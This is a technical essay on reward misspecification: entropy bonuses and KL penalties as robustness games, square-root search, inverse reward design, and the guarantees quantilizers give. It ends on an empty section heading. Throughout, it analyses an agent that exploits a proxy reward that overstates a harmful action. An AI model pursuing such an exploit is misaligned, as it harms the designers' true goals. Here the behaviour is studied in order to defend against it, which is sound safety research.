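Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, study a game in which randomizing helps. The agent first chooses a policy to maximize its expected reward, and an opponent then chooses the reward from a set to minimize it. Eysenbach and Levine prove that maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus solves this game for a particular set of rewards. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, had shown that the KL penalty corresponds to a similar game. Their adversary sees the policy and subtracts an amount from the reward of each action, but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. Its best response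 is to subtract most from the actions whose probability the agent has raised furthest above the reference. Without a KL penalty on the policy, the corresponding adversary cannot lower the rewards, and the agent can safely pick one action. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extend the analysis to other penalties.

This argument assumes not only doubt about the objective but also an opponent who responds to the agent's policy. A designer who forgets about lava makes that mistake before the robot has a policy, and the mistake stays the same when the policy changes. For such mistakes the opponent is fictional, as Nature was in the die game, and the game provides only a lower limit on the expected score, which holds even if the agent never meets an adversary. The game describes the situation more literally when other people adapt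 to the agent, as spammers do when they reword messages to get past a filter. The agent is then uncertain about its opponents' next move, but may know what its designers want.

### Searching without memory

Eysenbach and Levine also give an argument that doesn't assume an opponent. If a cookie is in one of two jars, an agent that always looks in the left jar may never find it. In their more practical example, a physician doesn't know what illness a patient has. The physician prescribes a treatment, the patient comes back if it fails, and the aim is to minimize the number of visits.

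Suppose the agent believes that option i is the right one with probability p(i), and that it tries option i with the same probability π(i) on every attempt. If i is right, the agent will need 1/π(i) tries on average. The expected number of tries is therefore

Σ p(i)/π(i).

We can minimize this subject to Σ π(i) = 1 by using a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each π(i) to zero. This makes p(i)/π(i)² the same for every option, so π(i) is proportional to √p(i), and the minimum number of tries is (Σ √p(i))².

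If the agent assigns probability 0.8 to the left jar and 0.2 to the right, the square roots of those probabilities are in the ratio two to one, so it should look left 2/3 of the time and right 1/3 of the time. This takes 0.8×1.5 + 0.2×3 = 1.8 tries on average.

| Way of searching | Expected tries |
|---|---|
| Always look left | Infinite |
| Look left 80% of the time, to match the belief | 2 |
| Look left half the time | 2 |
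| Look left 2/3 of the time | 1.8 |
| Look left, then right if the cookie isn't there | 1.2 |

Snider (2010), in *Optimal random search for a single hidden target*, derived the same rule for a searcher who must get very close to the target to find it. *Optimal potentials for diffusive search strategies* (2016) calls it the square-root principle. Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, applied it to security screening. If officers stop people in proportion to how suspicious they look, every term p(i)/π(i) equals 1, so finding one offender among N people takes N checks on average. This is no better than picking people uniformly at random, because the officers waste checks on stopping the same innocent people repeatedly.

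An entropy bonus can produce the square-root policy. An agent that maximizes expected reward plus β times entropy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(r/β), so a reward of log p(i) and a β of 2 give probabilities proportional to √p(i). At β = 1 the agent would match its beliefs and need 2 tries instead of 1.8. The result therefore depends on the right reward and the right β, and Eysenbach and Levine concede that their proof doesn't show where such a reward would come from. In their experiment, agents facing five options converged on the best policy after receiving noisy samples of a reward already built from the correct beliefs. This shows that an agent can learn the policy from a suitable reward, but not that the rewards designers write resemble the logarithm of anyone's beliefs.

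The last row of the table shows that the randomness comes from forgetting, although the argument begins with doubt about the goal. An agent that remembers looking in the left jar will look in the right one next, and needs 1.2 looks on average. Memory matters less when a search can miss. If a look in the correct jar finds the cookie only half the time, the best fixed order takes 3.0 looks on average and the square-root policy takes 3.6. Press found the same tendency in larger searches, because even the best ordered search must then recheck places it has already searched.

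Icard gives an example in which an agent with no memory should randomize even though it knows its objective exactly. A driver will come to 35 deserted stop signs. Each has a 10% chance of a hidden patrol officer, and a ticket costs 20. Stopping K times causes wear costing 1.1 to the power K. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and run three, but a driver with no memory of earlier signs can't follow it. Running each sign with probability 0.1 costs about 27.4 on average, compared with 28.1 for always stopping and 71 for never stopping.

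Counting tries also assumes that every failure does the same small amount of harm and leaves the agent free to try again. That assumption fails if a physician's prescription kills the patient, or if the agent with the old files deletes them when it should have copied them.

### When thinking is costly

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) model an agent whose deliberation has a cost, like an antelope that would be eaten if it stopped to compare every escape route. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the options depends only on probability, is higher for less probable outcomes, and adds up over successive steps. Only a logarithm satisfies these conditions, so the cost of settling on an option that had probability p is β·log(1/p). In the running example, this cost is 0.69β for A and 4.61β for D.

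If an agent ends up with a policy π instead of a single option, the penalty becomes β times the KL divergence of π from the reference distribution. The best policy maximizes E[r] − β·KL. It is found by *exponential tilting*, which reweights the reference distribution in proportion to exp(r/β).

An agent that solved this problem explicitly would do more work than one that simply maximized reward, which would defeat the purpose. Ortega and Braun therefore suppose that the agent examines options at random, keeps the best one so far, and stops when its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits. Its choices look random to an observer, even though it always takes the best option it has found.

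They offer a theorem that the gap between this search and exponential tilting shrinks exponentially as the number of draws rises. But with many draws both nearly always pick the top option anyway, and with few draws the two methods can differ considerably. In the running example, an agent that takes the best of five draws from the reference picks D about 5% of the time and C about 62%. Exponential tilting with β set to give D the same 5% picks C only about 23% of the time, because it responds to the size of the rewards and not just their order.

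Randomness that comes from limited computation has nothing to do with doubt about the objective. The agent can read the reward of any option it examines, and it treats that reward as correct. It usually avoids D only because it hasn't come across D, so it loses this protection as it examines more options. With 100 draws, it picks D 63% of the time.

Ortega and Braun's framework has separate parameters for how far the agent can optimize its actions and how pessimistic it is about what it doesn't control. An agent with unlimited resources and complete pessimism plans for the worst case and does not randomize. Randomizing wouldn't protect it, because the worst case in their framework comes after the action has been drawn.

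### Caution without randomness

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from doubt about the objective, but their robot still follows a single planned route. It infers which rewards the designer might have meant by assuming that designers tend to write proxy rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. It also assumes the designer expects it to take each route with probability proportional to the exponential of the route's reward, which is a maximum entropy distribution. The robot uses this distribution to infer what the designer meant, not to choose its own route at random.

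The robot then draws a sample of candidate rewards and picks the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the candidates. In tests on maps where 5% of the squares were lava, the robot avoided the lava far better than one that took the proxy literally, as long as it could recognize terrain types directly. It also did well with only raw, noisy readings, but did worse when the designer had defined the proxy on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

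The robot can look for the worst reward once for a whole route or separately at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version much more reliable. They suspect this is because it needs a sampled reward to be pessimistic about only one kind of terrain at a time, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every kind.

Unlike averaging, worst-case planning can choose a different action depending on where each objective's zero is set, and that choice of zero is arbitrary. In the file example, suppose we add 12 to every score for the case where the owner wants space. That objective still ranks the actions in the same order, and the averager still picks Z. But the worst score for Y is now 4 and the worst score for Z is still 2, so a worst-case planner that must pick one action switches to Y.

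The robot therefore needs a baseline against which to compare each candidate reward. If every candidate gives the starting position the same score, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Another baseline is the average behaviour that the proxy produced in the training environment, which draws an uncertain robot back toward what its designer has already seen. This second baseline worked best in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests. They think it did so because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps that a route much like the old ones was usually still available, and they expect the right baseline to depend on the situation.

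## Which errors in the reward does an entropy bonus protect against?

Eysenbach and Levine prove that an entropy bonus guards against a hostile choice of reward, but only when that reward comes from a particular set. The bonus therefore helps with a badly written reward only if the designers' mistake falls in or near that set.

Most practitioners add the bonus to encourage exploration rather than to protect against errors in the reward. An agent that learns by trial and error can settle on the first thing that works and keep reinforcing it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that the bonus keeps the agent trying other actions long enough to find better ones. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, often includes the bonus for this purpose. Another algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), makes entropy part of the main objective.

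### Deriving the softmax policy

For a single decision, the agent chooses probabilities π(a) that sum to one and maximize

Σ π(a)·r(a) − β Σ π(a) log π(a).

With a multiplier μ for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives r(a) − β log π(a) − β + μ = 0. The solution is the *softmax policy*,

π\*(a) = exp(r(a)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(b)/β) over all the actions b.

The softmax policy π\* is the only policy that maximizes the objective. If we substitute r(a) = β log π\*(a) + β log Z, the objective for any policy π becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. That divergence is zero when π is the softmax policy and positive otherwise.

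The more the proxy overstates an action's value, the more reliably the agent takes that action. In the running example with β = 2, the weights exp(r/2) for A, B, C and D are 1, 1.65, 2.72 and 148.4. The agent takes D with probability 148.4/153.8 ≈ 0.965, which gives an expected proxy reward of 9.70 and a true value of −9.60. D's proxy reward is 8 points higher than C's, so the agent is e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely to take D. If the proxy had overstated D further, at 20 instead of 10, the factor would be e⁹ ≈ 8,100.

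Entropy over n actions can't exceed log n, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this to show that the regularized policy is nearly optimal for the original reward. In a single decision, the agent gives up at most β log n of proxy reward compared with a pure maximizer. Here that limit is 2×1.386 = 2.77, and the agent gives up 0.30. The limit is reassuring if the reward is right, but it also keeps the agent close to the exploit if the reward is wrong.

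The exponential formula began as a way to predict people's behaviour. *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the use of maximum entropy in this field to work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's actions. Many distributions over routes fit the averages in a set of demonstrations, and Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the most entropy, much as Jaynes did for the die. When routes have predictable results, each route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its inferred reward. The guarantee about log loss applies here because the formula is forecasting what a person will do, but using the same formula to choose an agent's actions needs a separate justification.

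### The bonus as a KL penalty

Because KL divergence from a uniform reference over n actions is log n minus entropy,

E[r] + β·entropy = E[r] − β·KL + β log n.

The last term is the same for every policy, so an entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution select the same policy. The derivation also works for any other reference distribution, including the learned ones used to fine-tune language models, and the solution is then the exponential tilting described earlier.

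Now suppose the true reward of each action is r(a) − Δr(a), so that Δr(a) is the amount by which the proxy overstates it. A policy π falls short of its expected proxy reward by E_π[Δr]. To find a limit on this loss, take the reference and tilt it by the error:

q(a) = π0(a)·exp(Δr(a)/β)/M, where M = Σ π0(a)·exp(Δr(a)/β).

The KL divergence of π from q can't be negative. Writing it out gives

Σ π(a)·[log(π(a)/π0(a)) − Δr(a)/β + log M] ≥ 0,

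and rearranging gives

E_π[Δr] ≤ β·KL + β·log E_π0[exp(Δr/β)].

This inequality holds for every policy, every pattern of errors and every positive β. The first term on the right measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The second measures how serious the errors are under the reference, and a few large overestimates can dominate it because of the exponential.

Consider only the errors that satisfy

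Σ π0(a)·exp(Δr(a)/β) ≤ 1.

For these, the second term is zero or negative, so the loss is at most β·KL. The loss equals β·KL when Δr(a) = β·log(π(a)/π0(a)), which satisfies the condition because the sum is then Σ π(a) = 1. The penalized score E[r] − β·KL is therefore the policy's worst expected score over all rewards r − Δr for which Δr satisfies the condition. These rewards make up the *robust set*, and an agent that maximizes the penalized score gets the best possible worst case over the set.

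This relationship is an example of *convex duality*. A convex function, such as β·KL, is fully described by the linear functions that never rise above it. Each allowed pattern of errors Δr gives one of those linear functions, E_π[Δr].

### What the guarantee covers

In the running example with a uniform reference and β = 2, the softmax policy's KL divergence is 1.20, so its penalized score is 9.70 − 2.40 = 7.30. The worst reward in the robust set lowers D's reward by 2.70 and raises those of A, B and C by 7.30, 6.30 and 5.30, which makes every action worth 7.30. Ortega and Lee proved that the adversary's best reply to the best policy always leaves the agent indifferent between its actions, as in the equilibrium of a game.

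The designers' actual mistake does not meet this condition. The proxy overstates D by 20 and is right about the other three actions, so the sum is 0.75 + 0.25·e¹⁰ ≈ 5,507, and the limit is 1. Lowering D alone breaks the condition at any β, because 0.75 + 0.25·exp(Δr/β) is greater than 1 whenever Δr is positive. The adversary has to raise some rewards to lower others. For instance, it can lower D by 2 only if it also raises the other three by about 1.7 each. However much it raises them, it cannot lower D by more than β log 4 = 2.77.

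More generally, because the exponential is convex, every reward in the robust set has an average under the reference at least as high as the proxy's. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a proxy that overestimates the true reward on average under the reference, as a proxy with an undetected exploit tends to do.

The general inequality still applies to the mistake about D. Its second term is 2·log 5,507 ≈ 17.23, so the loss is at most 2.40 + 17.23 = 19.63. The true value is therefore at least 9.70 − 19.63 = −9.93, barely above the −10 from always taking D. The bound is weak because the policy is nearly that bad, with an actual loss of 19.30.

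A larger β gives a more spread-out policy:

| β | Probability of D | Proxy reward | Worst score over the robust set | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.965 | 9.70 | 7.30 | −9.60 |
| 5 | 0.666 | 7.03 | 5.10 | −6.28 |
| 10 | 0.450 | 5.08 | 4.13 | −3.91 |
| 20 | 0.343 | 4.11 | 3.67 | −2.75 |
| Infinite (uniform policy) | 0.250 | 3.25 | 3.25 | −1.75 |

No value of β makes the true value positive. The uniform policy takes D a quarter of the time, a share that depends on how the designers happened to list the actions. Every finite β makes the policy take D more often than that.

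The bonus protects better against errors that are small compared with β and go in both directions. If the errors under the reference are roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the second term of the inequality is about σ²/(2β). For σ = 1 and β = 2, that adds only 0.25 to the possible loss. The guarantee would be useful for an agent choosing among many similar options with slightly noisy rewards.

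The guarantee also holds only for the random policy. Eysenbach and Levine noted in 2019 that many researchers train with an entropy bonus but then evaluate the corresponding deterministic policy. In the running example, an agent that always took its most likely action would take D every time, at any finite β.

### Is the policy robust to its own reward?

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) wrote that the method is "*not* robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on." Brekelmans and colleagues concluded the opposite about the same policies. The difference comes from the constant β log n.

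Eysenbach and Levine analyzed the entropy bonus directly, without a reference distribution. Their condition on the errors is Σ exp(Δr/β) ≤ 1, with β set to 1 in most of the analysis. When there are several actions, every term in the sum must be less than 1, so every Δr must be negative. The set of rewards that meet this condition therefore contains only rewards that are higher than the original for every action. In the running example at β = 2, the worst of these rewards gives every action a value of 10.07. No policy could earn that much under the original proxy, whose highest reward is 10, so the original can't be in the set.

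Brekelmans and colleagues subtract the constant, 2.77, from every reward in the set and from the guaranteed score. This recovers the guarantee of 7.30 and the robust set derived above. The original proxy belongs to that set because leaving it unchanged gives Σ π0·exp(0) = 1. The two papers therefore describe the same policy facing the same adversary, and differ only in where they set the zero of the reward scale. The policy is robust to its own reward, but this is a weak claim because it means only that the policy earns 9.70 when it is guaranteed 7.30.

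The missing constant also explains why Eysenbach and Levine found, somewhat to their surprise, that a larger entropy bonus β shrinks their set. Without the constant, each reward in the set must exceed the original by enough to satisfy the condition, and the required amount grows with β. Once Brekelmans and colleagues restore the constant, a larger β enlarges the set, as one would expect. The guaranteed score also falls, as the table shows, so the agent has a weaker guarantee over a larger range of rewards.

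Eysenbach and Levine's theorem needs one correction. It allows the logarithm of the sum, added up over the steps of a task, to be as large as a tolerance ε on average. According to the theorem, the worst-case score equals expected reward plus entropy for some positive ε. But the minimization gives expected reward plus entropy minus ε, so that equality holds only when ε is zero.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka covered a much wider range of penalties in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021). They proved that a regularized policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst-case reward that the adversary picks. This means the policy is always optimal for some reward, which they found striking. In the running example, however, that reward makes every action worth 7.30, so every policy is optimal for it.

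The same thing happens in longer tasks. With an entropy bonus, Husain and colleagues' worst-case reward for a step is the value of the current state minus the discounted value of the next one, where discounting makes later rewards count for less. Adding up these rewards over a whole task cancels everything except the value of the starting state. The agent gets the same total whatever it does, so being optimal for that reward doesn't show that it behaves well.

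| Work | Decisions | Penalty | What the adversary may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega and Lee | One | KL to any reference | Change any reward, at a price that rises exponentially with the reduction |
| Husain and colleagues | Many | Any convex penalty | Change any reward, at a price that depends on the penalty |
| Eysenbach and Levine (2021) | Many | Entropy bonus | Choose from a set that, with distinct actions, only raises rewards |
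| Brekelmans and colleagues | Many | KL and related divergences | Lower some rewards if it raises others |

Ortega and Lee define the adversary's penalty differently from Brekelmans and colleagues, so the two papers' worst-case reward reductions differ by another constant, β log β, which doesn't affect the policy.

### What the experiments tested

In their best-known experiment, Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal. They trained one policy with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and another with almost no bonus, then placed a barrier in the way. The policy with almost no bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier. The other policy had learned many routes, some of which went around the barrier.

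In another test, the puck was moved partway through the task. Every policy did well when the puck stayed in place, but only the one with the largest bonus coped with large displacements. In a separate task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search found the change in the hole's position that would hurt each policy most. The policies with and without the bonus both handled small changes. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres only the one with the bonus succeeded, and beyond that neither did.

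These results show robustness only to changes in the world. The goal was right throughout, and the agent benefited from knowing several good ways to reach it. In the running example, the goal is wrong, and an agent that spreads out its choices takes D at least a quarter of the time. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem about changes in the world also requires designers to train on a different, more pessimistic reward, which includes the logarithm of the original one.

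The paper's one test of changes in the reward used four standard control tasks. Policies trained with and without the bonus both earned high ordinary reward, but only those trained with it did well on the worst-case reward from the theorem, r − log π. The average of r − log π under π is the expected reward plus the entropy, so the test scored both groups on the objective that only one had been trained to maximize. The result confirms that the training worked, but it doesn't show how either group would perform if the designer had made a mistake in the reward.

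Brekelmans and colleagues calculated worst-case rewards in a small grid world where an agent gets 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward the pill and raises the reward for moving toward the water. With a small entropy bonus, the agent barely departs from the single best route and withstands only slight changes to the reward. A larger bonus protects the agent against bigger changes but lowers the guaranteed score. Few designers would make this adversary's mistakes, since it must offset any reduction in one place with increases elsewhere.

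Designers who can list the rewards they are worried about can protect against them more directly. Eysenbach and Levine proposed finding a new training reward whose robust set contains the whole list, then maximizing that reward plus entropy. On ten small problems, each with five actions and five randomly drawn rewards, this method achieved an average of 91% of the best possible worst-case score. Acting uniformly at random achieved 60%, and maximizing a reward that gives each action its lowest listed value achieved 56%.

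In the running example, the list could contain the proxy and a version in which D carries a penalty of 20. The best training reward then leaves C at 2 and makes everything else extremely negative, so the agent always takes C, and the entropy bonus contributes nothing to that choice. This works because someone suspected D and added the second version to the list.

### Harm when the reward is right

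An entropy bonus changes the agent's objective, which can make the agent fail even when the designers wrote the reward correctly. In tasks with several steps, the agent values a state for the entropy its policy can have there as well as for the reward it expects. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a simple example. Actions are numbers from −1 to 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other first action leads to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other action gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1.

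The best plan is to enter the good state and then act precisely, but precise actions earn a smaller entropy bonus, because the entropy of a continuous action depends on the width of the range it is spread over. At β = 1, and ignoring a slight discount, the good state is worth about 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61, because the agent must keep to a range of width 0.2. The bad state is worth −1 + log 2 = −0.31, because the agent can act anywhere in a range of width 2. The bad state's entropy advantage of log 10 = 2.30 outweighs its reward disadvantage of 2, so the optimal policy with the bonus enters the bad state with probability 0.575. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on this problem, its policy centred on the actions that lead to the bad state, while PPO learned to enter the good one.

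They also proved a much stronger result for problems with continuous actions. Inserting extra states into any such problem can make the policy that is optimal under the entropy bonus behave in any chosen way at any chosen state, without changing the policy that is optimal for the reward alone. Each new state has one range of actions that leads to the original next state and another that leads to a dead end. Adjusting the widths of the two ranges and the reward at the dead end makes the new state as attractive or unattractive to the agent as one likes. Adding such states throughout the problem can make the entropy-regularized agent do as badly as the worst policy in the original problem. More training would not help, since the agent has correctly solved the problem with the bonus included. The extra states are designed to cause this failure, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary tasks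 have this structure.

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. These tasks have moments when only a narrow range of actions avoids failure. SAC did better on three other tasks, including one where the agent had to get around a wall and PPO got stuck.

The two algorithms differ in more than entropy, so the comparison alone doesn't identify the cause. Better evidence comes from a modified SAC that ignored the entropy term wherever that term greatly changed the estimated values, which mostly corrected the failures with the vehicle and the quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues don't offer it as a practical algorithm, because comparing the values with and without the entropy term is hard in large problems.

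*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) describes conditions under which the same preference for open options makes an agent safer. If failure rules out future actions, or carries a large enough penalty, the agent tends to avoid the edge of failure because it has more freedom elsewhere. The resulting policies withstand random noise in their actions. But in Zhang and colleagues' example, the bad state offers a completely free choice among equally poor actions. The safer result depends on designers identifying and penalizing the failures, which they had not done for D.

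### Long outputs from language models

Language models write in tokens, each a word or part of one, and a uniform distribution over tokens produces nonsense. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bonus can reach β log 100,000 ≈ 11.5β at every token. Small chances of a bad choice also accumulate over a long text. A model that makes a ruinous choice with probability 0.001 at each token has a 37% chance of writing 1,000 tokens without one, and less than a 1% chance of writing 5,000.

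*TRE* (2026) reports that a very small bonus, with a coefficient of 0.001 or 0.0001, improved performance on mathematics problems and the number puzzle Countdown when outputs had to be short. A coefficient of 0.01 cut performance on Countdown by 30%, even with outputs of at most 32 tokens. When the models were allowed longer outputs, the bonus cancelled out much of the benefit of the added length.

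*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) finds that an entropy bonus can drive a model to the uniform distribution during training. The logarithm in the entropy term amplifies the push on tokens with probabilities near zero, and a large vocabulary contains many of them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) concludes that the bonus's role in training language models is still unclear, because researchers have obtained strong results both with and without it. The review suggests applying the bonus selectively, since models are naturally less certain when they plan or change direction than when they carry out a step.

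## What does a quantilizer guarantee when the cost of its actions is unknown?

An entropy bonus guards against errors in both directions, but an undetected exploit only makes the proxy too high. Taylor designed the quantilizer for these one-sided errors. Its users don't have to know which actions carry a hidden cost, or how large the cost of any one action could be. They only have to assume that the hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the reference distribution is tolerable.

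MIRI presents the method as a formal version of *satisficing*, or settling for an option that is good enough. An ordinary satisficer accepts any option above a threshold, so it might build a maximizer to do its work, since that would meet almost any threshold. A quantilizer would seldom do this if the reference distribution gives that plan a very low probability.

### Choosing from the top fraction

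To choose an action, a quantilizer follows three steps:

1. It ranks the actions by proxy reward.
2. Starting at the top, it adds up their reference probabilities until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, it keeps only part of that action's probability.
3. It divides the probabilities it has kept by q, so that they sum to one, and draws an action at random.

In the running example with q = 0.1, D supplies 0.01 of the probability and C supplies the other 0.09. Dividing by 0.1 gives D a probability of 0.1 and C a probability of 0.9. The expected proxy reward is 0.1×10 + 0.9×2 = 2.8 and the expected hidden cost is 0.1×20 = 2, so the expected true value is 0.8, compared with 0.58 for the reference and −10 for a maximizer. At q = 1 the quantilizer copies the reference, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the reference sometimes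 takes.

A quantilizer weighs options by their reference probability rather than by the number of actions, so it doesn't matter how finely the options are divided. If D came in a thousand near-identical versions, they would still share a reference probability of 1%. But a policy that chose uniformly among actions would take one of them almost every time.

In most real problems, nobody can score every action. An approximate quantilizer draws N actions from the reference, scores those, and picks one at random from the best qN. With q = 0.1 and 100 draws, it picks D about 10% of the time and C about 90%, much like the exact version. The variant with the fewest draws sets N to 1/q and picks the single best one, which is known as *best-of-N sampling*. With ten draws, it picks D 9.6% of the time, C 79.7% and B 10.6%, for an average proxy reward of 2.66 and an average true value of 0.74.

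*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes drawing a quantilizer's actions from a generative model trained on human behaviour, but Jermyn doubts that the method is worth the computation. The quantilizer needs about 1/q samples to gain log₂(1/q) bits of selection. Ten samples give 3.3 bits and a thousand give only 10, so a larger model with more training may be a better use of the same resources.

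### The limit on hidden cost

Steps 2 and 3 ensure that the quantilizer's probability for an action, Q(a), never exceeds π0(a)/q. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of each action, with c(a) ≥ 0 and a mean of k under the reference. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (π0(a)/q)·c(a) = k/q.

The middle step requires costs that are never negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The expected hidden cost is at most ten times the reference's for a 0.1-quantilizer, and at most a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer. In the running example k is 0.2, so the limit at q = 0.1 is 2. The quantilizer's expected cost equals that limit because all of the cost comes from D, whose probability has risen by the full factor of ten.

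The same limit applies to the approximate version. Each of the N draws has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being the final choice, and action a appears N·π0(a) times on average, so its final probability is at most π0(a)/q. Sampling therefore loses some proxy reward but keeps the full protection, as long as the draws come from the reference distribution π0.

Subtracting the limit from the expected proxy reward gives a guaranteed true value of 2.8 − 2 = 0.8. If k were 0.3, the guarantee would be 2.8 − 3 = −0.2. An agent that cared only about the guarantee would then prefer to do nothing, if doing nothing is safe.

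The limit applies to the average loss from a single decision, so it treats a 10% chance of losing 20 the same as a certain loss of 2. This difference matters a great deal if the larger loss is irreversible. A long run of decisions needs separate analysis, and MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer gets the most proxy reward possible for a given limit on the worst-case cost.

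Take any policy π, and let R be its maximum ratio, reached at action a\*. An opponent who has seen the policy can put the entire hidden cost on a\*, setting c(a\*) = k/π0(a\*) and making every other action free. The mean cost under the reference is still k. Under π it is

π(a\*)·k/π0(a\*) = k·R.

By the earlier argument, no cost function with mean k can give a higher cost than this, so the worst-case cost is exactly k·R. It stays within k/q only if every ratio is at most 1/q.

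The quantilizer's policy achieves the highest expected proxy reward under that restriction, which caps the probability of each action a at π0(a)/q. If a policy gives some probability to one action while a higher-scoring action is still below its cap, moving probability to the higher-scoring action raises the expected score. This stops being possible only when the highest-scoring actions have reached their caps, as they have under the quantilizer's policy.

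A policy with a better guarantee can still have a worse outcome. Always taking C has a maximum ratio of 1/0.19 ≈ 5.3, so its worst-case cost is 1.05 and its guaranteed value is 0.95. The quantilizer with the same maximum ratio has q = 0.19, takes D 5.3% of the time, and guarantees a value of 1.37. But the actual cost is all on D, so always taking C is worth 2 and the quantilizer is worth only 1.37. Designers with real evidence about where the harm lies should use that evidence.

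The proof also shows why the quantilizer draws at random instead of always taking, say, the action at the 95th percentile. An agent that always takes action a has a maximum ratio of 1/π0(a), which is a million if there are a million equally likely actions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the limit disappears when actions form a continuum. The same is true of methods that pick the action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to human demonstrations.

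The opponent in this proof is fictional, like the ones in the reward games. An agent that knew how errors in its proxy were distributed could calculate the best percentile and always take the action at that percentile. But small mistakes about the distribution can change the best percentile a lot, and a quantilizer doesn't need to know the distribution.

### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

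Carey asked what happens when the proxy can also understate an action's value. In a *robust reward problem*, an action's true value is its proxy reward plus an implicit reward that the agent can't see. The reference distribution comes from human demonstrations, which Carey calls *k-adequate* if the implicit reward averages at least −k under that distribution. Carey looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed value over every implicit reward that meets this condition. Which policy is best depends on what else the agent knows about the implicit reward.

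| Limits on the implicit reward | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | A quantilizer | E_Q[proxy] − k/q − c·(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest proxy − c, or E_π0[proxy] − k |
| None | Imitating | E_π0[proxy] − k |

Taylor's theorem is the c = 0 case of the first row. A positive c weakens the guarantee because benefits from some actions can offset the costs of others in the reference's average. At q = 0.1, each unit of c lowers the guarantee by 9. Suppose action A has a hidden benefit of 0.4. The implicit reward then averages 0.5×0.4 − 0.01×20 = 0 under the reference, so k is zero. The 0.1-quantilizer never takes A but still takes D a tenth of the time, so it loses 2 on average.

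The second row limits hidden losses but not hidden gains. If no action can lose more than 5, maximizing, which always takes D, guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. The 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 2.8 − 5 = −2.2, because C and D could both lose 5 while a hidden gain of 1.6 on A keeps the reference's average at −0.2. If an action can lose as much as 20, maximizing guarantees −10, the quantilizer −17.2, and imitation 0.58. Carey proves that no policy can guarantee more than the better of maximizing and imitation. Any policy is a mixture of the reference and a remainder that leaves out at least one action, and the opponent can impose the maximum loss on the remainder while putting the compensating gain on the action left out. The policy's value is then a weighted average of imitation's guarantee and a number no higher than maximizing's guarantee.

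If the losses and gains from actions can be arbitrarily large, only imitating the reference has a guarantee. Every other policy takes some action more often than the reference does and another less often. An opponent can attach a large loss to the first action and a gain to the second, chosen so that the two cancel on average under the reference. For the 0.1-quantilizer, a loss of 100 on D and a gain of 2 on A would cancel under the reference but make the quantilizer lose 10 on average. Multiplying both numbers by a thousand would raise that average loss to 10,000, and the opponent can keep increasing them without limit.

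The first case seems reasonable for a narrow task in which people may forget to mention a harm but are unlikely to produce enormous benefits by accident. It is much less convincing for an agent with broad freedom to act, since ordinary actions can have long chains of consequences, good or bad. MIRI lists this among the limits Taylor found, noting that quantilizers do badly when the reference's ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

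Designers could restore a non-negative cost by counting only the harms, but k might then be too large to be useful. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 100 units of unforeseen harm and the other half do 100 units of unforeseen good. Harm and good cancel out on average, but the harms alone average 50 units per action. The limit on a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is ten times that, or 500 units, which rules out nothing because no action does more than 100 units of harm.

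MIRI mentions a variant called targeted-impact quantilization, which requires low impact only within a specified domain. It might bring more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional rise in cost. Jermyn could not follow the argument for it and thought it led to the same algorithm as before.

### Where the harm lies in the ranking

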